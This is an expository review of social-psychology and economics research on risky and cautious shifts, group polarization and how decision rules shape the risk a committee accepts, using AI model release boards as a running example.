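# Risky Shift, Groupthink and Risk Acceptance in Committee Decisions

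## What it means for a group to accept more risk than its members

Since the early 1960s social psychologists, and later economists, have studied whether people accept more risk when they decide together than when each decides alone. The question arises whenever a committee takes a risk on behalf of others, as when a jury might convict an innocent defendant or a panel of doctors votes on a new drug. According to Eliaz, Ray and Razin's *Choice Shifts in Groups* (2006), most researchers before 1961 expected groups to favour compromise and caution. Then James Stoner, in a master's thesis, reported groups that chose riskier courses than their members had chosen separately. Other researchers soon found groups that chose more cautiously than their members had.

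Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, now face the same question. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, commits its signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed with a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must set measurable criteria in advance. If a committee applies the criteria, and committees drift toward risk, then the company accepts more risk than its written criteria allow.

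### The basic terms

ISO Guide 73, the international vocabulary of risk management, defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". The wording comes from the entry *risk acceptance* in the dictionary of SNIA, a data-storage trade association. By that definition, a board that approves a product without knowing about its flaw runs the risk from that flaw without accepting it.

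A choice shift is any difference between a group's decision and the average of its members' separate decisions before discussion. According to a reference article from the database publisher EBSCO, which uses the same definition, the group's decision may be better or worse than the average member's. A risky shift is a choice shift toward the riskier option, and a cautious shift is one toward the safer option. For example, five trustees might separately choose to put 20, 30, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of a fund into shares, an average of 34 per cent. If they agree on 45 per cent after a meeting, they have made a risky shift of 11 percentage points.

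A group's initial lean is the side of the scale's neutral point on which its members' average opinion lies before they talk. On a scale from 1 (refuse) to 7 (approve), with 4 as neutral, a committee whose members average 5 leans toward approval. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, use the lean to distinguish choice shifts in general from group polarization, the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction of its initial lean. A committee that moves from 5 to 6 has polarized, while one that moves from 5 to 4.5 has shifted without polarizing.

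A decision rule turns members' votes or opinions into the group's decision. Majority and unanimity are decision rules, and so is letting the chair choose. The psychologist James Davis generalised this idea in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973) with the "social decision scheme", a table that lists every way the members might split before discussion and gives, for each split, the probability that the group chooses each option. Eleven people choosing between approval and refusal can split in twelve ways. Under simple majority, a 6–5 split for approval always ends in approval. If each side's chance of winning is instead proportional to its numbers, the same split ends in approval 55 per cent of the time. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer stress in *Bias in Judgment* (1996) that such a table covers far more than the formal voting rule, because it sums up everything that happens between private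 opinion and outcome, including persuasion. A board whose charter requires a majority may in practice follow another scheme, for instance if two determined objectors usually get their way.

### Five members, five limits

Suppose a five-member board decides whether to release an AI model. Before any discussion, each member writes down the highest chance of serious harm at which he or she would still approve the release: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all five trust the same estimate of the actual chance of harm, so they disagree only about how much is acceptable. The mean of their limits is 2.72% and the median is 1%.

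Under majority rule, a model passes if at least three of the five members accept the estimated risk. Three members accept an estimate of 0.8%, so a model with that estimate passes, but only two accept 1.5%, so a model at that level fails. The group's limit is therefore 1%, the limit of its middle member. Requiring unanimity lowers the group's limit to 0.1%, the strictest member's limit, and letting any one member approve raises it to 10%, the most lenient member's limit.

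| Decision rule | Highest risk the group accepts | Against the mean (2.72%) | Against the median (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 0.1% | more cautious | more cautious |
| Four of five must approve | 0.5% | more cautious | more cautious |
| Majority | 1% | more cautious | the same |
| Any two may approve | 2% | more cautious | riskier |
| The group adopts the mean | 2.72% | the same | riskier |
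| Any one may approve | 10% | riskier | riskier |

Before any discussion in this example, the group that decides by majority shows a cautious shift of 1.72 percentage points, and the group in which any one member may approve shows a risky shift of 7.28 points. The two groups have the same members with the same opinions.

Most of the gap between the mean and the median comes from the member whose limit is 10%. If the five limits were instead 0.1%, 0.2%, 2%, 2.2% and 2.5%, the mean would fall to 1.4% and the median would rise to 2%, so majority rule would produce a risky shift. The result also depends on the scale used. An analyst who thinks of small risks in powers of ten would average the logarithms of the original limits, which gives exactly 1%, and would find no shift under majority rule.

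### The average member and the typical member

Whether a group is riskier than its members' average is therefore a different question from whether it is riskier than its median member. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, imagines jurors whose separate awards in a lawsuit average $1.5 million, with a median of $1 million, and asks how the jury's award will compare with those figures. A verdict of $1.2 million would be below the average but above the median.

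Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009) concluded in *Group versus individual decision-making* that nobody can tell whether people behave differently in groups without first specifying how groups combine opinions. If the options lie along a line, and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting picks the median member's favourite. When opinions are lopsided, the median differs from the mean, so comparing average group and individual choices, as most of the older experiments did, will show a shift even if no member changed their mind.

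The same economists tested this and published the fuller results in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups* (2015). They put 130 students into groups of five and gave them ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery paid $6.00 or $4.80, the other $11.50 or $0.30, and the chance of the higher prize rose in steps from 0 to 90 per cent. Each member first wrote down in secret what the group should choose. The five then agreed on a joint answer in a private room, with no experimenter present and no voting rule. Half the time, the experimenters paid the whole group according to one member's secret answer, so that those answers mattered.

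Members picked the safer lottery 6.31 times out of ten on average, and groups picked it 6.41 times. By the usual definition, this is a cautious shift, small but statistically significant (p = 0.037). However, the average group median was 6.44, and the groups did not differ detectably from it (p = 0.449), so the shift came mainly from the lopsided spread of opinion among members. When Ambrus and colleagues estimated how much weight each position in the group carried, they could reject the hypothesis that only the median counts. The most cautious member and the second most daring one also influenced the result, and their effects roughly cancelled out.

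Their last session showed that "alone" is also ambiguous, because a person can choose alone for themselves or for the whole group. Students took the safe lottery an average of 6.56 times when they chose only for themselves and 6.29 times when they chose alone for the group. This difference is larger than the shift between members and groups in the full experiment, but the session was too small to show whether it is real. A study that compares people's choices about their own money with committees' choices about everyone's may be measuring this difference. A release body's decisions should be compared with what each member would decide alone on the public's behalf.

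When the choice is a plain yes or no, majority rule has a related effect, which Kerr and colleagues attribute to sampling. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people eligible for a committee would take the risk. If members are chosen at random and the majority always wins, 68 per cent of five-member committees will take it, and 75 per cent of eleven-member ones. Popular options become more popular in groups for the same reason that a coin slightly biased towards heads will almost certainly show more heads than tails over a thousand tosses. They illustrate this with the 1992 American presidential election, in which a 6-point lead among voters became a 37-point lead in the electoral college without any voter having to change their mind.

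### Whether the group takes more risk than it should

None of these comparisons shows whether a group takes too much risk. Judging that requires a standard from outside the group, such as a law, a cost-benefit analysis, or a limit set by someone with authority. For example, a committee that decides whether to release an AI model could be more cautious than its average member but still far too lax if it accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe for a slightly better chatbot.

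Kerr and colleagues measure how far individuals' choices and groups' choices each lie from the ideal ones, then subtract one distance from the other. The result depends on which choice is ideal. Suppose 60 per cent of individuals favour a risk and 75 per cent of eleven-member committees accept it. If taking the risk is correct, 40 per cent of individuals get it wrong but only 25 per cent of committees do. If refusing is correct, 60 per cent of individuals and 75 per cent of committees get it wrong. The same shift towards risk is therefore an improvement only in the first case. Kerr and colleagues also reviewed experiments on bias, found no general pattern, and concluded that whether groups or individuals are more biased has no simple answer.

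A group can be right to take a risk that every one of its members would have refused alone, as Sobel (2006) proves in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*. Suppose that a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe before anyone examines it, and that a reviewer should approve it only when at least 95 per cent sure that it is safe. Three reviewers run different tests, and each test leaves its reviewer 80 per cent sure, so each would refuse. But 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, and if the tests err independently of one another, reviewers who pool their results should multiply those odds. This gives 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is about 98.5 per cent, so the group should approve. Sobel also shows that if we know nothing about how the members' pieces of evidence are related, almost any group decision could be the best response to what the group knows, whatever its members recommended separately.

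The proof assumes that members want the same thing and pool everything they know. Committees often don't meet these conditions. Kerr and colleagues cite experiments in which members tended not to mention information that only they held. It matters as much that members' evidence is independent. If three reviewers are each 80 per cent sure after reading the same test report, they should still be 80 per cent sure after comparing notes, because they have only one piece of evidence between them. Becoming 98 per cent sure would mean counting that evidence three times.

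### Decisions, advice and private opinions

When a committee has the power to decide, its decision rule determines how much risk the organisation accepts. At an estimated risk of 0.8%, the five-member body above votes 3–2 to release the model, and it is released. If the same committee is only advisory, an executive or official reads the 3–2 vote and may approve the release, refuse it or ask for more tests. The risk the organisation accepts then depends on what that person does with the advice. The vote also doesn't show how strict each member is, since it would be 3–2 whether the strictest member's limit was 0.1% or 0.7%. Sobel notes that his model also applies to advisory committees. A decision-maker who knows what each adviser saw can reasonably go further than any of them recommended, just as the three reviewers could.

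A member may also vote differently from how they would choose alone, even if nobody has persuaded them. Eliaz and colleagues work out when this happens. Let *a* be the chance that one member's vote decides the outcome, and *b* the chance that the group picks the safe option when it does not. Voting for the risky option raises the probability of the risky outcome by *a*. Under expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, a person who is indifferent between the two options alone therefore stays indifferent in the group. But many people give special weight to the step from a sure thing to a gamble, a departure from the theory known as the Allais paradox. Such a person votes for safety when the group will probably choose it anyway (a high *b*), because a risky vote would make a nearly certain outcome less certain. When the group will probably gamble anyway, a risky vote removes little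 certainty, and the same person votes for risk.

The default option can therefore affect how members vote. If only a unanimous vote can replace a safe status quo with a risky alternative, *b* equals 1 and the model predicts a cautious shift. If the risky option goes ahead unless everyone agrees to stop it, *b* equals 0 and the model predicts a risky shift. The theorem covers only one voter's preferences and leaves out discussion among members.

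Discussion may change the members' own opinions, and some researchers reserve the term "choice shift" for that change. Friedkin and Johnsen compare the members' average attitude before and after discussion and leave the group's formal decision aside. Their measure can give a different result from one based on the decision. If the five-member body requires unanimity, it settles on 0.1%, but its members may still hold their original limits, so only the measure based on the decision would show a shift. In the lottery experiment by Ambrus and colleagues, opinions did change. When students joined a new group and again wrote down a secret choice, they had moved about 39 per cent of the way from their own previous choice to their previous group's, and those who had held the most extreme views moved most. In a committee that meets repeatedly, one decision may thus affect the opinions members bring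 to the next.

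## The risky shift and the experiments that tested it

### The Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire

Most of the early evidence on groups and risk comes from the Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire, developed by the psychologists Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach. It contains twelve short stories in which someone must choose between a safe course and a risky one that would turn out better if it worked. In one story, an electrical engineer with a wife and child has a steady job with a modest salary and a good pension. A new company offers him more money and a share in the business, but it may not survive. Respondents imagine advising the engineer and tick the lowest chance of the company surviving at which he should take the job: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10. Respondents who think the engineer should stay whatever the odds tick a last box, which counts as 10 in 10.

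A low score therefore means a high tolerance for risk. Suppose six people answer 3, 7, 7, 7, 9 and 9, an average of 7, and then agree as a group on 5. They have made a risky shift of 2 points, from wanting an average 70 per cent chance that the company would survive to accepting a 50 per cent chance. The question has no correct answer, and the participants never learn what happened to the engineer.

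### Stoner's result and its repetition

Stoner (1961), in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, gave the questionnaire to male management students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each student answered alone, then joined a group of six that discussed every item and had to agree unanimously on an answer. On most items, the groups accepted lower odds of success than their members had when answering alone.

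Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1963), in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, found the shift toward risk intriguing because there were decent reasons to expect otherwise. People who have to agree can do so most easily by meeting near the middle, where nobody gives up much, which predicts a group about as bold as its average member. Anyone who argues for a gamble also risks looking foolhardy in front of the others, which predicts a group more careful than that.

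Stoner's students were all men training to be managers, who may have thought that boldness was part of the job. In *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962) therefore repeated the experiment with liberal arts students at the University of Colorado, in 14 groups of six men and 14 groups of six women. Both the men's and women's groups shifted toward risk. When members answered again in private after the discussion, their own answers had moved the same way, and the change was still there among the men whom the researchers could retest two to six weeks later. Students who filled in the form twice without any discussion did not shift, so the effect did not come from seeing the questions a second time. Because members' private answers changed too, it was also more than politeness toward the group. The researchers attributed the shift to diffusion of responsibility,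 the idea that people who decide together each feel less answerable for the result.

### Twelve stories from one form

Even in these first experiments, groups did not shift toward risk on every story. On the one about an engaged couple who have begun to quarrel and must decide whether to marry, groups tended to ask for better odds than their members had asked for. Frode Nordhøy's 1962 thesis, written at Stoner's school, and a 1968 paper by Stoner reported further shifts toward caution.

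*Risk and conservatism in group decision-making* (1968), by Madaras and Bem, identified two changes to a story that would turn a group toward caution: introducing conflicting moral values, and letting the consequences of failure fall on people who had no part in the decision. Madaras and Bem also found groups more pessimistic than individuals about whether the risky course would succeed. They concluded that researchers should be more careful about extending the laboratory results to complex decisions. This was something of a retreat for Bem, who had written with Wallach and Kogan five years earlier that it would be "most surprising" if the shifts they had found had no counterpart in government bodies.

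The average shift on the questionnaire thus depends on which stories are in it. Twelve stories about quarrelling couples would probably have produced a cautious shift. This matters because most researchers used the same task. Dion, Baron and Miller, who reviewed the field in 1970, found that 80 per cent of all research on the risky shift relied on this one questionnaire. Runyan's master's thesis at Michigan State University, *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds* (1971), summarises their other criticisms. Researchers tested their own favourite explanation and ignored the rest, although the explanations were compatible with one another. The tests were also weak. Some experimenters, for example, tried to study the effect of friendship by letting strangers chat for a few minutes. Groups may also have chosen greater risks only because their answers had no consequences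 for anyone.

### Exam questions and the threat of nausea

Wallach and colleagues, the Colorado team, had already tested choices with real stakes in a 1963 experiment. They paid 336 students for correct answers to old college entrance questions and let them choose how hard each question would be. The easiest questions, which 10 per cent of a national sample had failed, paid 17 cents, and the hardest, which 90 per cent had failed, paid $1.50. Prizes rose with difficulty so that every level was worth about 15 cents on average. Students first chose levels for five questions alone. For the next five, some kept choosing alone, while others met in groups of three and had to agree on a level that each would then attempt for his or her own money.

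Men who continued alone chose questions 2.4 percentage points harder than before, while men who decided in groups chose questions 5.6 points harder. This difference is small and significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The shift was much larger when the group decided and one member then answered for all three, so that everyone's prize depended on him. But when men had that same responsibility without discussion, each privately choosing a difficulty level that might decide the others' prizes, they moved 1.6 points toward easier questions. The women shifted only when the group itself picked the member who would answer, although women had shifted on the questionnaire the year before.

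Choosing a hard exam question is also a different kind of risk from betting on a throw of dice. A group that becomes convinced through discussion that it is good at antonyms will choose harder questions without becoming more willing to take risks.

Bem, Wallach and Kogan (1963), in *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences*, avoided that problem by threatening people with pain. They told 126 men that they were recruiting for studies of problem-solving after exposure to odours, flavours, sounds and other stimuli, some of which caused nausea, headaches or stomach cramps. Each man chose how large a chance of the side effect he would accept. A 10 per cent chance paid $2.80 and a 90 per cent chance paid $25, but anyone who fell ill would receive only a dollar. The probability of collecting the money multiplied by the amount was about the same at every level, so a higher risk meant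 a greater chance of illness and no more expected pay. There were no odours, but the men believed in them when they answered, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

Sixteen of the 18 groups that discussed the choice moved toward risk, by a little over 5 percentage points on a scale with ten-point steps. The men's private answers afterwards had also moved toward risk, by about 4 points. Yet men who expected to discuss their choice but had not yet done so moved toward caution by about as much as the others moved toward risk. This is the best evidence from the 1960s that discussion itself can make a group bolder when its members think they have something to lose. The participants were all male students, in groups of three, choosing only for themselves.

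### Gambling on two lights

Other researchers used real money and found a leaning toward caution instead of a risky shift. Clement and Sullivan reported this result in "No risky shift effect with real groups and real risks", and Runyan lists an experiment by Flanders with the same outcome.

The most instructive experiment is by Robert Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues (1969), because the direction of the shift changed with the odds. In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, 84 male undergraduates guessed 360 times which of two lights would come on next. For some of the men, one light came on 60 per cent of the time and paid 1 cent for a correct guess, while the other came on 40 per cent of the time and paid 1½ cents. For the rest, the split was 80 to 20 and the payoffs were ¾ of a cent and 3 cents. Each light was therefore worth 0.6 cents a guess on average, and betting on the rarer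 one was the risky choice. All the men guessed alone for the first 180 trials. Half then continued alone, while the other half formed groups of three that had to agree on every guess within 20 seconds.

At odds of 60 to 40, the men who later formed groups picked the rarer light 51.6 per cent of the time when alone and 46.6 per cent of the time as groups, a significant shift toward caution. At 80 to 20, the men picked the rarer light 26.4 per cent of the time over their last 90 trials alone and 37.7 per cent of the time as groups. This shift toward risk just missed statistical significance, although men who continued alone were drifting toward caution.

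In an earlier experiment, Zajonc's team had seen a cautious shift at 60 to 40, and had guessed that people care more about being right when others are watching. A person who wants to be right should bet on the more common light, especially when it comes on four times as often as the other, so the team had expected a stronger cautious shift at 80 to 20. The 80 to 20 result ruled out that explanation.

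Majority voting does not explain the results either. If three men each pick the rarer light 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority will pick it only 21.6 per cent of the time. That is a cautious shift, but the real groups moved toward risk. If each man picks it 51.6 per cent of the time, the majority will pick it 52.4 per cent of the time, a slight risky shift, but the real groups moved toward caution. Zajonc and colleagues then proposed another model in which nobody's taste for risk changes. They also noticed that the more risk men had taken alone, the further their group moved toward caution (correlations of −0.49 and −0.89). This is partly arithmetic, since a group whose members start high has more room to come down.

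The stakes were tiny, and making 180 quick guesses in a row is not much like working through a committee's agenda. Still, the experiment shows that similar groups in the same setting can shift toward either risk or caution when only the odds and payoffs differ.

### Friends, strangers and other people's wages

Runyan built a paid task as close as possible to the questionnaire. He put 173 students into 48 groups of three to five and gave each group the case of a man, real or imaginary, who was writing an essay for $2. The group could leave his pay alone or gamble with it. The longest shot was a 10 per cent chance of $20, the safest gamble a 90 per cent chance of $2.25, and if a gamble failed the man got $1. Each member first wrote down the lowest chance of success he or she would accept, and then the group had to reach a consensus. (The real man was an accomplice.)

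Runyan varied whether the group members were friends or strangers, whether their decision bound the essay writer or only advised him, and whether they gambled with the pay of a real man they had seen through a window or of one they only imagined. Each variable divided the groups in half.

Whether the man was real made no detectable difference, which Runyan took as support for the hypothetical questionnaire. Whether the group members were friends and whether their decision was binding did matter. Runyan measured each shift as a fraction of the distance the person could still have moved toward the end of the scale. On this measure, friends shifted toward risk by 0.51 and strangers by only 0.07. Groups that gave advice shifted by 0.49, and groups whose decision was binding by only 0.09. People in the advisory groups were also bolder before the discussion began, asking on average for a 51 per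 cent chance of success, against 67 per cent for people whose decision would be binding.

Runyan chose the prizes to give all the gambles about the same expected value, but his calculations mistakenly leave out the dollar that the essay writer kept after a loss. With that dollar included, the 10 per cent gamble was worth $2.90 on average, the even-odds gamble $2.50 and refusing to bet $2. Groups that moved toward risk were therefore also raising the essay writer's expected pay, and some of them may have worked this out. That would not explain why friends and advisers moved further than others, unless they were also better at calculating expected value.

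Friendship does not always make groups bold, either. Runyan cites a 1969 study in which Chandler and Rabow asked families to advise the father on the usual dilemmas. The families chose more cautiously than groups of strangers did.

### Paid lotteries

Economists took up the question in the 2000s with simpler tasks, usually lotteries with stated odds and cash prizes. Shupp and Williams (2008), in *Risk preference differentials of small groups and individuals*, asked for the highest price people would pay for a lottery ticket. In the working-paper version, 52 individuals and 16 groups of three priced nine lotteries, each with a prize of $20 per player and a chance of winning between 10 and 90 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of $20 is worth $2 on average, so a top price of $1.50 gives a ratio of price to value of 0.75, and a lower ratio means more caution. Groups were more cautious than individuals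 when the chance of winning was low but tended to be less cautious when it was high. In seven of the nine lotteries, prices also varied less among groups than among individuals. Groups may therefore make fewer extreme choices even where they are no more cautious on average.

In *Comparing Small-Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery-Choice Experiments* (2008), Baker, Laury and Williams used a menu of paired lotteries much like that of Ambrus and colleagues. On average, groups and people choosing alone switched from the safer lottery to the riskier one at about the same point, though they differed at particular odds. In a second experiment, the same people chose alone, then in a group, then alone again, and the groups picked the safer lottery more often than their members had alone. Later reviews therefore tend to list the paper as evidence of a cautious shift. Masclet and three colleagues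 also found a cautious shift in a 2009 experiment with self-employed and salaried workers.

By contrast, *Individual and group preferences over risk*, a laboratory study of groups that decided by majority, reports that small groups chose much as individuals did, but larger ones took more risk, and the shift grew with group size. Majority voting alone could produce some of this shift, since it magnifies popular choices. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (2016) calls this direct effect of the decision procedure "aggregation" and separates it from the effect of communication. Experiments in which groups talk until they agree usually measure both effects together.

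The newest of these experiments took place in a student canteen in Kiel, Germany. In *Can gender diversity prevent risky choice shifts?*, Lima de Miranda, Detlefsen and Schmidt (2025) recruited 492 people leaving lunch and formed 164 groups of three strangers. Each group had to agree on one of six coin-toss lotteries. The first paid each member €4 whichever way the coin landed. The gap between the two prizes widened with each lottery, and the sixth paid €9 or €1. Members also chose privately from the same six lotteries, half before the group met and half after, and the order made no difference.

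| Experiment | Group size | Task | How the group decided | Direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shupp and Williams | 3 | Highest price for a lottery | One joint price | Cautious for long shots, slightly risky for likely wins |
| Baker, Laury and Williams | 3 | Menu of paired lotteries | One joint choice per pair | None on average against separate individuals, cautious against own members |
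| Ambrus and colleagues | 5 | Menu of paired lotteries | Free discussion, no voting rule | Slightly cautious against the mean, none against the median |
| *Individual and group preferences over risk* | Varied | Paid lotteries | Majority | None in small groups, risky in larger ones |
| Lima de Miranda and colleagues | 3 | One of six coin-toss lotteries | Consensus, face to face | None overall |

The average private choice in Kiel was lottery 3.48 and the average group choice was 3.58, a difference well within chance. But the researchers had predicted that the mix of men and women would matter. Groups with two or three men chose 0.29 of a step more risk than their members' average private choice, while groups with two or three women chose 0.07 of a step less. The difference between the two kinds of group is significant (p = 0.042), and it remains when the researchers control for how much risk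 the members preferred alone.

It is less certain that the mostly male groups shifted at all. Their average shift was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 1.45 across 79 groups. That is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. The shift was also not significant when measured against the median member. Men in this sample took more risk than women when deciding alone, as they often do in tasks that include a sure payment, and Lima de Miranda and colleagues warn that the whole effect might be smaller in a task without one. They did not test groups with equal numbers of men and women, because each group had three people. It would be premature to choose committee members based on these results.

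Their survey of earlier work is perhaps more useful than the new result, because it sorts the findings by task. Groups have shifted toward caution when pricing lotteries or choosing from menus of paired lotteries. Sutter (2009) and Nieboer (2015) found risky shifts in an investment game, in which people receive some money and decide how much of it to stake on a bet that pays off on average. Harrison and colleagues (2013) found no systematic difference between groups and individuals. The direction of the shift seems to depend on the task, as it did with the quarrelling couple and the two lights forty years earlier. But the pattern is not perfect, and too few experiments have given the same groups several tasks to show which feature of a task matters.

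An average near zero can also hide much movement. In Kiel, 57 per cent of groups chose their median member's lottery, 24 per cent chose a riskier one and 18 per cent a safer one. The groups that moved, in either direction, went about two steps on the six-step menu. Some of that is noise, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. But noise cannot explain why 16 of 18 groups in Colorado accepted a greater chance of nausea while men who merely answered twice did not shift, or why Zajonc's groups became more cautious at 60 to 40 in two experiments. Group decisions do differ from individual ones, but they are not generally riskier.

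## Group polarization and what sets the direction of a shift

Group polarization is the best-known explanation for whether a group moves toward risk or caution. A committee whose members mostly favour a gamble before a meeting should come out bolder, and one whose members mostly favour safety should come out more cautious.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that discussion has this effect even on opinions unrelated to risk. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, their participants were 140 male secondary school students. The students rated statements about Charles de Gaulle or about Americans from −3 to +3, then met in small groups and agreed on joint ratings. The average for de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and the average for Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The change remained when the students answered privately again.

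*Group-Induced Extremization* (Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, 1973) reviews ten published studies on subjects from race relations to the character of people in photographs. All ten reported more extreme positions after discussion, though the shifts were often modest. On a scale six points wide, opinion of de Gaulle moved by about a quarter of a point and opinion of Americans by about half a point.

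### What counts as polarization

A group has polarized if discussion moves its average opinion further from the neutral point, on the side where it started. Let M₁ and M₂ be the group's mean before and after discussion, and let s be +1 if M₁ lies above the neutral point and −1 if it lies below. The group has polarized if s(M₂ − M₁) is positive and moderated if it is negative. *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion* uses an index of this kind in an experiment on where to dispose of soil removed during the Fukushima clean-up.

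A group can polarize without any member becoming more extreme. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude imagine four people with opinions of +5, +2, +1 and −2, an average of +1.5. If the person at −2 moves to neutral (0), the average rises to +2, so the group has polarized. But the members' average distance from neutral has fallen from 2.5 to 2.

Conformity, a person's move toward the view of others, caused the polarization in that example. It can also reduce polarization. If the person at +5 had come down to +2 instead, the average would have dropped to 0.75. Most of the experimental groups probably had a minority on the opposite side from the majority, so Lamm and colleagues suspected that most of the published shifts came from minorities who joined the majority's side.

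Convergence means that members' opinions draw closer together, regardless of how their average changes. In a 1936 experiment, Muzafer Sherif asked people to judge how far a point of light had moved, and their answers drifted toward a common middle. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* contrasts this with polarization and notes that Sherif's groups did not reach consensus through discussion. Convergence and polarization can also happen together. In *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014), opinions within each group drew together while the averages of different groups moved apart.

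In politics, "polarization" usually means that a population is splitting into hostile or distant camps. *Knowledge through social networks* points out that this often conflicts with the meaning in group research, where a whole group moves the same way. Group polarization can contribute to the political kind when people talk only to their own side. In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop grouped people with similar views on race and measured their attitudes on a scale from −9 to +9. After discussion, the more prejudiced groups went from −1.10 to −3.01 and the less prejudiced ones from 2.94 to 3.41, which widened the gap between them from about 4 points to 6.4.

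Mixed groups behave less predictably. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two online deliberative polls in which people from 32 countries read balanced briefings and talked in small moderated groups. Disagreement grew on some questions and shrank on others. It consistently shrank in a control group that answered the survey twice without deliberating, so a study without such a group could credit discussion with a change that would have happened anyway. An earlier review of eighty papers, *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), also found no general rule. According to Goyal and colleagues, about half the papers reported more polarization and half reported less.

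### Diffusion of responsibility

The first explanation of the risky shift was diffusion of responsibility. Someone who gambles alone and loses has nobody else to blame. In a group of six, each member has only a share in the decision, expects less regret if the gamble fails, and so accepts worse odds. EBSCO describes the same idea in terms of anxiety, which falls when members believe they share the risk.

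This was a natural explanation in 1962, when most known shifts were toward risk. But it predicts that groups will always be bolder than their members, and the same groups that accepted worse odds on other stories demanded better odds for the quarrelling couple, even though they shared responsibility just as much. Jagau and Offerman (2017) recount in *Defaults, Normative Anchors and The Occurrence of Risky and Cautious Shifts* that researchers came to see the regular appearance of cautious shifts as a strong reason to doubt the theory.

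In *Pessimism-Optimism and Risk Taking in Individual and Group Contexts*, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Kogan (1970) gave ten of the questionnaire's stories to 130 male students in Mannheim. Some groups of four discussed the lowest chance of success at which the character should take the risk. Other groups discussed how likely the risky course actually was to succeed, and their members then privately wrote down the lowest chance they would accept.

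The lowest acceptable chance of success fell from 51 to 40 per cent in the groups that discussed how much risk to take, but barely changed, from 49 to 51 per cent, in the groups that discussed the likelihood of success. Discussing a risky choice was therefore not enough to make people bolder. Members of the first set of groups stayed at 40 per cent when they answered privately at the end, with no one to share responsibility with. This counts against a possible defence of the theory, that the second set of groups did not shift because they had no joint decision to share responsibility for.

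In the Mannheim experiment, the students who had agreed to accept worse odds also became more pessimistic about the odds. The lowest chance of success they would accept fell by more than 10 points, but their average estimate of the actual chance fell too, from 52 to 43 per cent. The estimate was about 1 point above the lowest acceptable chance before the discussion and about 2.5 points above it afterwards, so on these averages the groups had hardly become keener on the gamble. A risky shift may therefore not lead a committee to approve more gambles if the members also come to see the gambles as more dangerous.

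### Persuasive arguments and social comparison

Reviews by Myers and Lamm (1976) and Daniel Isenberg (1986) established persuasive arguments and social comparison as the leading explanations of group polarization. Isenberg concluded that both contribute and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect.

The first theory is based on the fact that nobody knows every argument on an issue. Suppose there are nine equally strong arguments, six for a gamble and three for safety, and each of three members knows two for the gamble and one for safety. Everyone leans toward the gamble by one argument. If they all know different arguments and share them, everyone learns all nine and leans toward the gamble by three. If they all know the same three arguments, nobody learns anything new, so nobody should move. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) gives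 a formal version in which members base their first opinions on samples of the available arguments, then combine those samples through discussion.

Social comparison theory explains the shift without new arguments. People like to think they are at least as bold as their peers when boldness is admirable, and at least as careful when care is admirable. When they discover that others are just as bold or careful, they move further in the admired direction to regain their standing. On this theory, hearing the others' positions should be enough to cause a shift.

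Myers, Wong and Murdoch (1971), in *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift*, tested the two against each other with 30 groups of students at Hope College in Michigan. In ten groups, members told one another their answers without discussion. In another ten, they argued about the stories but were not allowed to reveal their answers, and in the last ten they did both. Three stories usually produced risky shifts and three usually produced cautious ones. Myers and colleagues added the two shifts together, so a larger total meant more polarization.

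| What the groups exchanged | Shift toward risk on risky stories | Shift toward caution on cautious stories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Arguments only | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

All three totals were significant, but the differences among them were not. The experiment shows that groups can polarize in either condition, but only weakly suggests that arguments matter more. The researchers also did not completely hide the answers. Students who had heard only arguments guessed the others' first answers to within 2.1 steps on average, slightly better than the 2.4 they would have managed for strangers.

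Two other results from Hope College favour the persuasive-arguments explanation. Before the experiment, students thought they were bolder than their peers on the risky stories. But after Myers and colleagues adjusted for the risk each student first accepted, those who thought they were bolder by the widest margin shifted no more than the others. Students with high scores on a college entrance test also started further in the popular direction (a correlation of 0.40), which makes sense if they had already thought of more of the arguments.

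In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein tested a case where the theories make opposite predictions. They split groups into two camps of similar size with opposing views. Social comparison theory predicts that each camp will move further toward its own side. Persuasive arguments theory predicts that the camps will move closer together if each hears many good arguments it had not considered. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the camps moved much closer together. The groups' averages also polarized as usual, but this shift was much smaller.

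This is strong evidence that arguments matter, but the version of the theory that depends on *new* arguments has less support. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups in another deliberative poll. Groups moved toward the side that received more support in discussion, and the link was stronger where speakers justified their views better. It made no comparable difference whether the arguments were new to the group. The study did not assign people to hear particular arguments, so it cannot establish what caused the change.

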